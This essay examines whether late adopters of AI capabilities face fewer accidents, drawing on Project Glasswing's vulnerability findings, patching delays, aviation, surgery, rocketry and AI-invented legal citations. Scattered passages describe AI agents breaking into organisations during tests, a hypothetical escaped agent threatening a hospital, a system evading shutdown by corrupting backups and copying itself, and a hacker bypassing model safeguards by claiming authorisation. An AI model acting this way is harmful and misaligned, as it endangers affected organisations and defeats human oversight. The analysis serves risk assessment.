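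Defences have to be in place before the capability reaches late adopters. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from computer security and concerns misuse, specifically whether software flaws are fixed before criminals can use AI to exploit them.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare before a capability becomes widely available. It usually begins when a frontier model first shows the capability, but Toner thinks a clear forecast can start it sooner. She believed the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to being able to provide that help.

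Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release. Toner approves of the existing practice, in which developers keep the newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Governments and companies can also start the buffer earlier by forecasting better, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Her ideas for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools into widely used security software, and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. She offers these only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in computer security or biosecurity.

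Toner also describes how the strategy could fail. Someone could discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, closing the buffer without warning. The defences could take too long to install. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, during economic and geopolitical turmoil, and she thinks the chances of coping would then be poor. She does not apply the argument to AI takeover.

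### Where a defence can act

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harmful event occurs, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two stages. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that take the spread of the capability as given and act on the other three.

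The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff in order to steal secrets. The table's last column extends the framework to an accident in which an AI agent escapes from one organisation and threatens a hospital.

| Kind of measure | What it tries to prevent | Against deceptive emails | Against an escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The dangerous use | Keep staff's contact details private | Cloud companies refuse computing power to unidentified customers |
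| Defence | The first harmful event | Train staff to recognise such emails | The hospital fixes the flaw that would let the agent in |
| Remedy | The wider damage | Plant false documents among the real ones | The hospital restores its records from a backup |

Premise 4 uses "defence" loosely to cover all three. Bernardi and colleagues cite one precedent that does concern accidents. In the UK, collisions between vehicles and pedestrians rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. But a society facing catastrophic accidents would need to adapt before the harm occurred.

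### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer deliberately. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave early access to organisations whose software many others depend on. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) named launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 50 organisations were taking part by late May and that about 150 more, in over 15 countries, joined later.

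Finding flaws was the easy part. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of this total, because Anthropic withholds details until patches are widely installed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that the company is asking people to trust it.

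More information is public about Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Their maintainers are often volunteers. The table combines information from the progress report, the Cloud Security Alliance's account and Anthropic's public dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
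| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But reports arrived much faster than patches, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average pace of patching between the two dates, clearing that backlog would take almost four years.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day window can no longer explain much. More than five months after 22 May, only 39% of the flaws reported by that date had a known patch, even if all 629 patches were for those flaws.

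Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average could include only flaws that had been patched, which was 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. The slowest cases were still waiting, so the true average was probably a good deal longer.

Anthropic's dashboard and its public ledger, which lists findings individually, give different counts of fixed flaws. In September the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202, according to Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger's count had risen to only 217 by November. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and didn't check it well enough. By either the dashboard's or the ledger's count,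 fewer than 2% of the possible flaws had a known fix.

Some of the other reports don't need a fix. Anthropic sent 63% of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34, found that 19 described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

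Other recipients of the reports were more positive. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The low patch count therefore overstates the remaining danger, though by an unknown amount. Each false alarm also takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

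Fixes came faster when the organisation that found a flaw also controlled the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using an ordinary Claude model through another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies working on their own code. Early access therefore helped most where paid engineers were already available to act on the findings.

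To relieve the bottleneck, Anthropic launched a free scanner in October that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, skipping the human review that had slowed reporting. Maintainers then have to check the findings themselves, and Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that can already keep up. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also reports $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new $35 million fund. The fund gives out Claude credits, which could help maintainers write patches but can't pay them for their time.

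### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it, and Anthropic says its count does not show whether people have done so. In mid-October 2026, Linux's developers changed four lines of code to fix a flaw that could let an attacker take over a server remotely without logging in. Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). One researcher found about 2.1 million servers that were reachable through the affected feature and saw signs that someone was already searching for them. Administrators who knew about the problem could switch the feature off in the meantime.

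Organisations also delay patches to test them first, because a bad patch can stop a working system. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airports around the world in 2024. The update was meant as a defence, and the disruption spread so far because so many organisations had installed the same product.

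Administrators then have to find a time when the system can go offline, which is difficult in a hospital or a power station. Ee and Kraprayoon write that hospitals, utilities and ports often run old systems and compete for security staff with better-funded employers such as banks. Some equipment may never get a fix, because flawed hardware can stay in service for decades and software makers eventually stop supporting old products. Hackaday reports that Microsoft has postponed this problem for Windows 10 by extending free updates until October 2027.

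AI has also greatly increased the number of patches to test. Microsoft released around 100 security fixes a month in 2025, but over 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Administrators can choose which to install first. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Hackaday.

Even serious and well-publicised flaws can go unpatched for months. In May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread through Windows computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

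Attackers may soon need far less than two months. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Releasing a patch can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance calls the patch a complete blueprint in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*.

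Installing patches is much slower. Infosecurity reported in October 2026 that Moody's had found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Comparing those three months with a few hours shows how long organisations could be exposed once later holders have the same skill, though it overstates the present danger because the hours are for a model that few people could use.

These delays would use up at least half of the buffer. If writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes another three months, together they take about three and a half months. AISI put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at 4 to 7 months, which leaves between two weeks and three and a half months for finding the flaw, checking it and telling the maintainer.

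Defences can spread much faster when one company controls the updates. In October 2026, a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys behind eight security certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies the identity of websites. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours of the report and Mozilla within three. Hackaday expects the lasting trouble to come from software other than browsers.

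### Whether open-weight models made the delay pointless

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals will fail. He describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that his work was authorised, and together they flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a free model on his own computer. He therefore argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5, and focus on improving security instead of restricting access.

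Uren concedes that open-weight models were still worse at finding and exploiting flaws, which was the skill Anthropic had restricted. AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 a month later supported this. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore probably delayed attacks that use newly discovered flaws, but not ordinary break-ins that rely on known weaknesses.

It is less clear how much time this gained, because other people were finding some of the same flaws. Garrity lists 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen AI find a bug that a different researcher later found independently. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* also reports the security company Aisle's claim that its AI agents outperform Mythos in several tests, though Aisle has an interest in saying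 so.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, don't expect it to last either. They put the open-weight lag at about eight months and argue that a delay is worth having only if defenders use it. They cite China's experience with Covid-19 as a warning. Lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. So they want governments to decide which defenders need help first, adapt AI tools to places such as hospitals and waterworks, and send engineers to install them. One US programme is already spending over $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

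Both sides therefore want better defences and disagree mainly about whether delay helps produce them. Evidence from Glasswing suggests that delay helps large software companies quite a lot and volunteer maintainers much less. It also disadvantages defenders who are left out. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see which abilities are coming, and worries that restrictions will make this harder.

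### Defences against accidents

Managed access is better at preventing misuse than accidents, because a trusted organisation can have an accident too. In April 2026, the month Anthropic launched Glasswing, its models began breaking into real organisations during tests. Defenders have some time before the capability spreads to criminals, but its first holder can cause an accident on the first day. Only defences already in place or prepared from a forecast could limit such an accident.

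Many ordinary security measures should still help once they are installed. Patches, strict default settings and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) make it harder for an escaped agent to get into other people's systems. Anthropic recommends the last two because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. Backups limit the damage if an agent deletes records, provided the agent couldn't reach them and staff have practised restoring from them. These judgements are based on how the measures work, since Glasswing counted flaws and did not measure how much damage an errant agent could do on a well-defended network.

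The list of exploited flaws may be less useful for preventing accidents than for preventing crime. It records what human attackers have chosen to use, and criminals prefer flaws they can profit from. An agent looking for any way around an obstacle might use a flaw that no criminal had used, and an organisation that had patched only the listed flaws would be vulnerable.

Defences against intruders also do little when the failing agent belongs to the organisation itself. Multi-factor authentication, for example, checks who is logging in, so it wouldn't stop an agent that already has access from deleting a database. Security executives in TechTarget's report also recommend giving each user or program only the access it needs and containing problems so that they can't spread to the rest of the network. These measures are more useful here.

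Speed and scale are harder to defend against. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that many poorly protected organisations have survived because human attackers were scarce and chose other targets. A system that can act in thousands of places at once removes that protection, whether or not anybody intends the harm. WannaCry is a partial precedent. People released it deliberately, but it then spread from computer to computer by itself.

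Recovery also becomes harder when many organisations need it at once. Suppose a country's specialists can rebuild two hospitals' computer systems a week (the numbers here are invented). They could handle one failure a month, but if a shared flaw disabled 100 hospitals on the same day, the last would wait 50 weeks. Ee and Kraprayoon make the same point about Covid-19, which overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than the hospitals could take them in.

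A system that was trying to avoid being stopped would be even harder to defend against. It might corrupt the backups weeks before doing anything noticeable, or copy itself to old machines that nobody patches. Neither the Glasswing figures nor the patching records involve loss of control of this kind, so they leave premise 4 untested for such a system. They do support the premise for harm that enters through known software flaws, as long as people install the fixes.

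## Newcomers' accident records in aviation, surgery and rocketry

Nobody has run advanced AI systems for long enough to show whether late adopters have fewer catastrophic accidents than early ones. Older technologies have longer records, which can help show how many lessons newcomers inherit from earlier adopters. In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe within three years was 1.9% if newcomers inherited every lesson and 24% if they inherited none.

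Most technologies fall between these extremes. An airline gets much of its safety from the aircraft it buys, while a surgeon has to learn a skill and a new rocket company has to make its own design work.

### Airliners

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by technology. It covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats and counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures anyone. The rates are ten-year averages, because a few crashes can distort a single year's figure.

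| Generation | First in service | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 (2025) |

The figures come from different decades because Airbus stops plotting a generation once it makes fewer than a million flights a year. Regulation, training and safety culture also improved over those decades, and Airbus partly attributes the lower rates to them. Comparing generations 3 and 4 in the same year removes some of the effect of these improvements, and the newer generation's rate is still less than a third of the older one's. This comparison could still be skewed, since the two generations may fly different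 routes for different airlines.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Flight envelope protection lets them block a command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, generation 4 aircraft have 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than generation 3, and had none in the last decade. The rate of accidents in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground had already fallen by 87% between generations 2 and 3.

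A new airline gets these protections with its first delivery, even if nobody there knows which crashes led to them.

Aviation also meets the condition for total risk to fall as use grows. Airbus counts about 23 million flights in 2005 and 35 million in 2025, while the yearly rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.39 to 0.09 per million flights. That works out to about nine fatal accidents in 2005 and three in 2025.

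Airbus has an interest in these figures, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including that crash would raise the generation 4 rate only slightly, as that generation now makes around 21 million flights a year. Airbus also puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in generation 3, so the older generation's rate includes the aircraft's two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The airline association IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, compared with three in Airbus' narrower count.

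The 737 MAX also shows that buyers inherit a product's flaws. An automatic system that pushed the nose down contributed to two crashes at different airlines, less than five months apart. The first crash revealed the flaw, but the aircraft still had it at the time of the second.

Airbus groups accidents by aircraft, so its figures can't show whether new airlines are as safe as established ones flying the same model. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that, according to management researcher Vinit Desai, older airlines have more experience of failure and fewer accidents. New airlines may therefore be less safe, apparently because some of what they need to know doesn't come with the aircraft.

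### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts using a camera and long instruments. Surgeons adopted it for gallbladder removal within a few years around 1990. The most feared accident is an injury to the main bile duct, which usually happens because the surgeon mistakes it for the smaller duct leading to the gallbladder.

*The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* reports that these injuries occurred in under 0.2% of the older, open operations but in 0.5% to 1.5% of keyhole operations in the early 1990s. Most of the first keyhole surgeons had taken a course of one to three days and then gone back to operating without supervision. Their experience was in open surgery, where they saw the anatomy from a different view and could feel the tissue.

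*The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) covers 55 surgeons who had performed 8,839 of these operations. Thirteen of the surgeons caused a total of 15 bile duct injuries, and 90% of the injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases.

Those first 30 cases make up at most 1,650 operations, or 19% of the total. The injury rate was therefore about 0.8% in a surgeon's first 30 cases and about 0.02% afterwards. The second figure rests on only one or two injuries and is well below the national rates found in later studies, so the real difference is probably smaller. But a surgeon's early cases clearly still carried extra risk even after thousands of colleagues had performed the operation.

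The study can't fully separate the effect of a surgeon's inexperience from that of the technique's newness, because these surgeons did their first cases when everyone was still learning the technique. The better test is whether surgeons who trained later had safer first cases.

The fall in national injury rates since the early 1990s doesn't by itself show that newer beginners are safer. At the two rates above, a surgeon's injury rate would average about 0.4% over the first 60 operations and 0.04% over the first 1,000. A profession's average can therefore fall tenfold as its members gain experience, even if new beginners are no safer than earlier ones.

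More direct evidence suggests that later beginners did do better. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, a study of 637,765 American patients, uses the injury rate in ordinary keyhole surgery as its benchmark for robotic surgery, citing evidence that surgeons now get past the keyhole learning curve by the end of their formal training. In the early 1990s, surgeons went through that curve alone, on their own patients.

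Jung, Choi and colleagues (2017) compared 151 operations by one trainee with 277 by an experienced surgeon. Neither caused a bile duct injury. The trainee averaged 62 minutes per operation and the experienced surgeon 52. Complications occurred in 6.6% of the trainee's patients and 3.3% of the experienced surgeon's, a difference that could be due to chance. The absence of injuries is encouraging but weak evidence, because at the injury rates of the early 1990s a surgeon would still have had a 10% to 47% chance of completing 151 operations without one.

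Training has not removed all the risk. *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy*, a Czech study, cites American research in which the rate of injuries needing surgery levelled off at 0.23% even as surgeons gained experience. It also cites a study that attributed 30% of bile duct injuries to surgeons who had done 200 or fewer cholecystectomies in the previous five years. Surgeons who had done more accounted for the other 70%, so inexperience can't explain most of the injuries.

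The rate of bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal looks like a hazard floor, and it isn't obviously lower than the rate in the open surgery it replaced. Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues (2024), in *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, give a range of 0.08% to 0.3% from large studies and add that the injuries tend to be more severe than in open surgery. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* says that major injuries still occur at a consistent rate after three decades.

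Newcomers to surgery have also only partly adopted one known safeguard. Surgeons who are unsure what they are looking at during an operation can inject dye and X-ray the bile ducts. Hannah, Bloom and Schwaitzberg (2025) suggest in *Project interpret cholangiogram at the SAGES 2024 Education & Innovation Center* that surgeons underuse this check partly because many, especially trainees, aren't used to reading the images.

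### Rockets

A new rocket company can hire experienced engineers and read about earlier failures, but it has to build and fly its own design, whereas a new airline can buy finished aircraft and a new surgeon can train under an experienced one.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, examined whether launch organisations learn more from success or from failure. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that their data cover more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012) reports 443 failures and 36 organisations. By either count, 9–10% of launches failed.

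A logistic regression was used to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures changed the odds that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference. The model also allowed for knowledge fading over time, and it estimated that organisations kept 89% of what they learned from a failure after one year but only 34% of what they learned from a success. At those rates, 56% of the lessons from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1% of the lessons from a success.

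The method has a serious problem, however. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that predict failure from running totals of past successes and failures. The paper tested this kind of regression on random data, in which nobody learns anything, and nearly always found significant effects.

Between one launch failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same, while the total of successes rises until the run ends, by definition, in another failure. Successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. The regression offsets this by making past failures seem protective, which looks just like learning from failure. The paper then used a better method on liver transplants and found little sign that surgeons learned from failed operations. It did not reanalyse the rocket data, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but their result is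 much weaker evidence than it first appears.

Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) avoid this problem in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* by counting all of a rocket's recent launches, whether they succeeded or failed. They analysed 1,934 government launches between 1985 and 2024, of which 96.3% succeeded. Doubling the number of times a rocket family had flown in the previous two years cut its failures by about a third, which is close to the best rate of improvement NIST gives for equipment testing. The result held when the economists allowed for how buyers choose rockets, which matters because reliable rockets might be chosen more often.

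This kind of learning depends on use, as in Gans's model of AI adoption, so a newcomer starts without it. Su and colleagues also exclude launches from each rocket family's first year, so their estimate doesn't cover the earliest and probably riskiest flights.

What a newcomer can learn from other organisations' failures is harder to measure, but some knowledge does seem to pass on. The Space Review reports that the US aviation regulator and Air Force estimate a new rocket's chance of failure from first flights since 1980, excluding the earliest launches, when almost nobody knew how to build a working rocket.

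But SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on each of its first three flights from 2006 to 2008, despite nearly half a century of other people's experience. Elon Musk later said that a fourth failure would have put the company out of business. Two more recent newcomers, Blue Origin and Isar Aerospace, each flew a new rocket for the first time in early 2025. Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) reports that Blue Origin's flight succeeded and Isar Aerospace's failed shortly after lift-off. By comparison, only 3% of all orbital launch attempts failed in 2024, according to Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025).

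Teal Group (2023) attributed 20 of the 27 orbital launch failures in roughly three years to small rockets, many of them from little-known companies. This is consistent with newcomers failing more often, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of successful launches.

The clearest case of one rocket programme benefiting from another's experience is the 2006 merger of Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's launch businesses. The US competition regulator allowed the merger partly because it expected a shared workforce and technology to make both companies' rockets more reliable. Consistent with this, Su and colleagues found that launches of one rocket seemed to improve the other's reliability as well. Most later AI developers will have much less contact with the first developer to hold a capability than these two companies had with each other.

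Newcomers may also learn from a misleading selection of cases. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that the organisations available to study are mostly survivors, because failed ones have disappeared. A company that copies SpaceX's willingness to risk early failures can't easily see how many others took the same risk and went bankrupt. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) lists 216 existing or planned small rockets and notes that ABL, once a prominent entrant, has left the business.

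### Where lateness helped, and whether AI is similar

Late adopters benefited most when the product stayed the same long enough for earlier lessons to apply. By the end of 2025, generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights, and a lesson from any of them could apply to an aircraft an airline bought the next year. A rocket company with a new design can use much less of what others have learned. AI models change quickly. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after Kimi K3.

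A later deployer that rents a model is like an airline with respect to the model itself, but more like a surgeon when it connects an agent to its own records and permissions. A later developer that trains its own model is closer to a rocket company, although it can copy published methods and sometimes another model's outputs.

Accident investigations also helped, especially in aviation, where official investigators look for causes that apply beyond the airline that had the accident. Even there, AVweb reports that IATA is worried that late investigations are holding back safety improvements. AI has a partial equivalent in the detailed accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published of their models' break-ins in 2026, but the companies largely chose what to examine and disclose.

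AI is furthest behind on required training. Airline pilots have to qualify on each type of aircraft they fly, and surgeons now learn keyhole operations under supervision over several years. A company can give an AI agent access to its customer database even if no one there has any training, which puts it in much the same position as a surgeon in 1991 who had just taken a weekend course in keyhole surgery.

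Finally, in all three fields, someone was always left to learn from an accident. A crash can kill hundreds of people without grounding every airline for good, and most rockets that explode have nobody on board. AI accidents have also been survivable so far, but the diffusion-lag argument is about catastrophes, and the worst of those might not be. None of these three records includes an accident that ended the learning, and no long record could, because it would have stopped at that accident.

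If the first catastrophic AI accident could leave no chance to learn from it, developers and deployers would have to learn from near misses instead. Organisations tend to be bad at this. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later, foam damaged another shuttle, Columbia, during its launch, and all seven astronauts died as a result. According to strategy+business, it took this accident for investigators to interview more than 200 people, go through 30,000 documents and recommend 29 changes.

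## Known failures that new AI users repeat in courts and in software

Chatbots that invent court cases and coding agents that delete data were both widely known failures before most of today's users started using AI. Neither failure is catastrophic, and they are useful here only for testing whether knowledge of a failure reaches new users and changes what they do.

### A famous mistake with a simple fix

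On 22 June 2023, Manhattan judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Their client was suing the airline Avianca. By June 2026, other courts had cited the decision, *Mata v. Avianca*, 289 times by one legal database's count, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

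This should be an easy test for the diffusion-lag argument, because the failure was public, the users were professionals who could lose money and reputation, and the fix was to look up each case before citing it. Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, wrote at the time that the story would "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. By May 2025 there were 116 known cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month, and Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had "naively assumed" the story would have that effect.

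The count comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for Maryland's bar association, gives the database's yearly US figures: 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July.

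Fines did not prevent the rise. US courts imposed fines, most often between $1,000 and $5,000, in 97 of the cases from 2025. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges.

### Which lawyers courts catch

After *Mata*, some lawyers still didn't know that AI could invent cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. In many, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, so having one accident doesn't always prevent another, although some of the five may have filed the second brief before a court objected to the first.

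Lawyers working alone (65) and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (51) made up 90% of the 129 firms and government offices involved. Most law firms are small, so this doesn't prove that small practices are more accident-prone. But they don't seem to use AI more than large firms do. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, 18% of lawyers working alone used AI, compared with 46% at firms of 100 or more, according to LawSites' *ABA tech survey finds growing adoption of AI in legal practice* (2025).

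A large firm can have one person draft a brief and another check it, which a lawyer working alone can't do. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support. These pressures make AI attractive to these lawyers and also leave them less time to check what it produces.

Some lawyers may also have concluded from *Mata* only that ChatGPT was unreliable. Those who bought a specialised legal research tool instead would still have needed to check every citation. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool, but research tools from Westlaw, a legal database company, appeared in six and those from its competitor Lexis in three.

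Many law firms had done little to teach their staff about these failures. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports a survey by 8am, a legal software company, in which 54% of respondents said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and planned none. Only 9% said their firm had a written policy that it actively enforced. These figures somewhat overstate the neglect, since 45% of respondents worked alone and had nobody else to train.

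### Cases per user

The number of users also grew, so more cases don't necessarily mean that users became more careless. Several surveys give a rough idea of how fast use grew. 8am's survey covers all kinds of legal professionals, the American Bar Association's covers lawyers in private practice, and the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys’ AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) covers Texas lawyers.

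| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US cases in the database | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 (to 27 July) |
| Lawyers' cases | – | – | 208 | 256 (to 27 July) |
| Self-represented litigants' cases | – | – | 308 | 405 (to 27 July) |
| AI use, American Bar Association | 11% | 30% | – | – |
| AI use, 8am | 27% | 31% | 69% | – |
| AI use, Texas | – | 30% | – | 62% |

The 8am figures are for the years in which people answered the surveys. The years for the first two come from ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025). LawSites dates those two a year later, using the year the reports came out.

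In 8am's survey, the share of legal professionals using AI grew 2.2-fold from 2024 to 2025. Lawyers' cases grew at least 5.6-fold over the same period, a minimum that assumes lawyers were responsible for all 37 cases in 2024. Cases per user therefore rose at least 2.5-fold. If lawyers accounted for 40% of the 2024 cases, roughly their share since then, cases per user rose more than sixfold.

The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is much less certain. Total US cases grew by a factor of 3.4, while the number of AI users grew by a factor of 2.7 in the American Bar Association's survey and only 1.15 in 8am's. Cases per user rose by either measure, but little can be inferred about a trend from 11 cases, and the figures don't separate lawyers from other litigants.

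In early 2026, lawyers' cases were running at about 450 a year, more than double the 2025 total. AI use can't have grown as quickly from the 69% that 8am found in autumn 2025, since even universal use would be only a 45% increase. But that survey came late in a year when use was growing fast. If average use over 2025 was nearer 50%, and almost every lawyer used AI in 2026, cases per user would barely have changed.

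Estimates of growth in users also depend on the survey. 2Civility's *Future Law* reports one that found 79% of legal professionals using AI in both 2024 and 2025, so by that measure growth in users explains none of the increase in cases. Above the Law's *Legal tech adoption* (2025), however, finds that several surveys agreed on about 30% for 2024. The American Bar Association's survey never defined AI, so people answering different surveys may have had different tools in mind.

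### Users, uses and detection

A rise in cases per user doesn't mean that each use became riskier. The number of recorded cases is the product of four things:

users × AI-assisted filings per user × share of those filings with a false citation × chance that a court catches and records it

The third term is the accident rate per use. Surveys measure only the first term. From 2024 to 2025, the product of the other three must have grown at least 2.5-fold. If each user made 60% more filings with AI's help, and courts became 60% more likely to catch and record a false citation, those two changes would explain the minimum increase without any change in the accident rate. If the true increase per user was sixfold, filings per user and the chance of catching and recording a false citation would each have to have grown about 2.5-fold to explain it.

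Both probably grew. By autumn 2025, 28% of legal professionals used AI every day and another 31% several times a week, although there is no comparable figure for the year before. Judges and opposing lawyers also had more reason to check citations after so many cases, and Charlotin had begun collecting those cases.

The database leaves out any false citation that nobody noticed. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, and discussed AI more than in passing. UNC Law Library notes that its own searches also find only people who were caught by a court that reported it. Alert judges push the trend up, but judges who come to regard invented citations as routine may mention them only briefly, and the database would then omit those cases.

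Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports a much more reassuring rate of one documented case for every 41,000 US court cases since the start of 2023. Clio sells software to law firms, and its denominator includes every case in which nobody used AI. The figure suggests that documented incidents are rare across the court system, but it doesn't measure the risk of drafting a brief with AI.

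### People who go to court only once

Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of US cases in both 2025 and 2026. They fit the diffusion-lag argument worst because many are beginners whenever they arrive. They don't take professional training courses or read bar journals, and a person who sues only once will never use what they learned.

Self-represented litigants are unlikely to have learned from *Mata* that AI can invent cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that they are often unaware of this risk, and lack access to the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations. They may not think to look up a citation, and may find it hard to do so.

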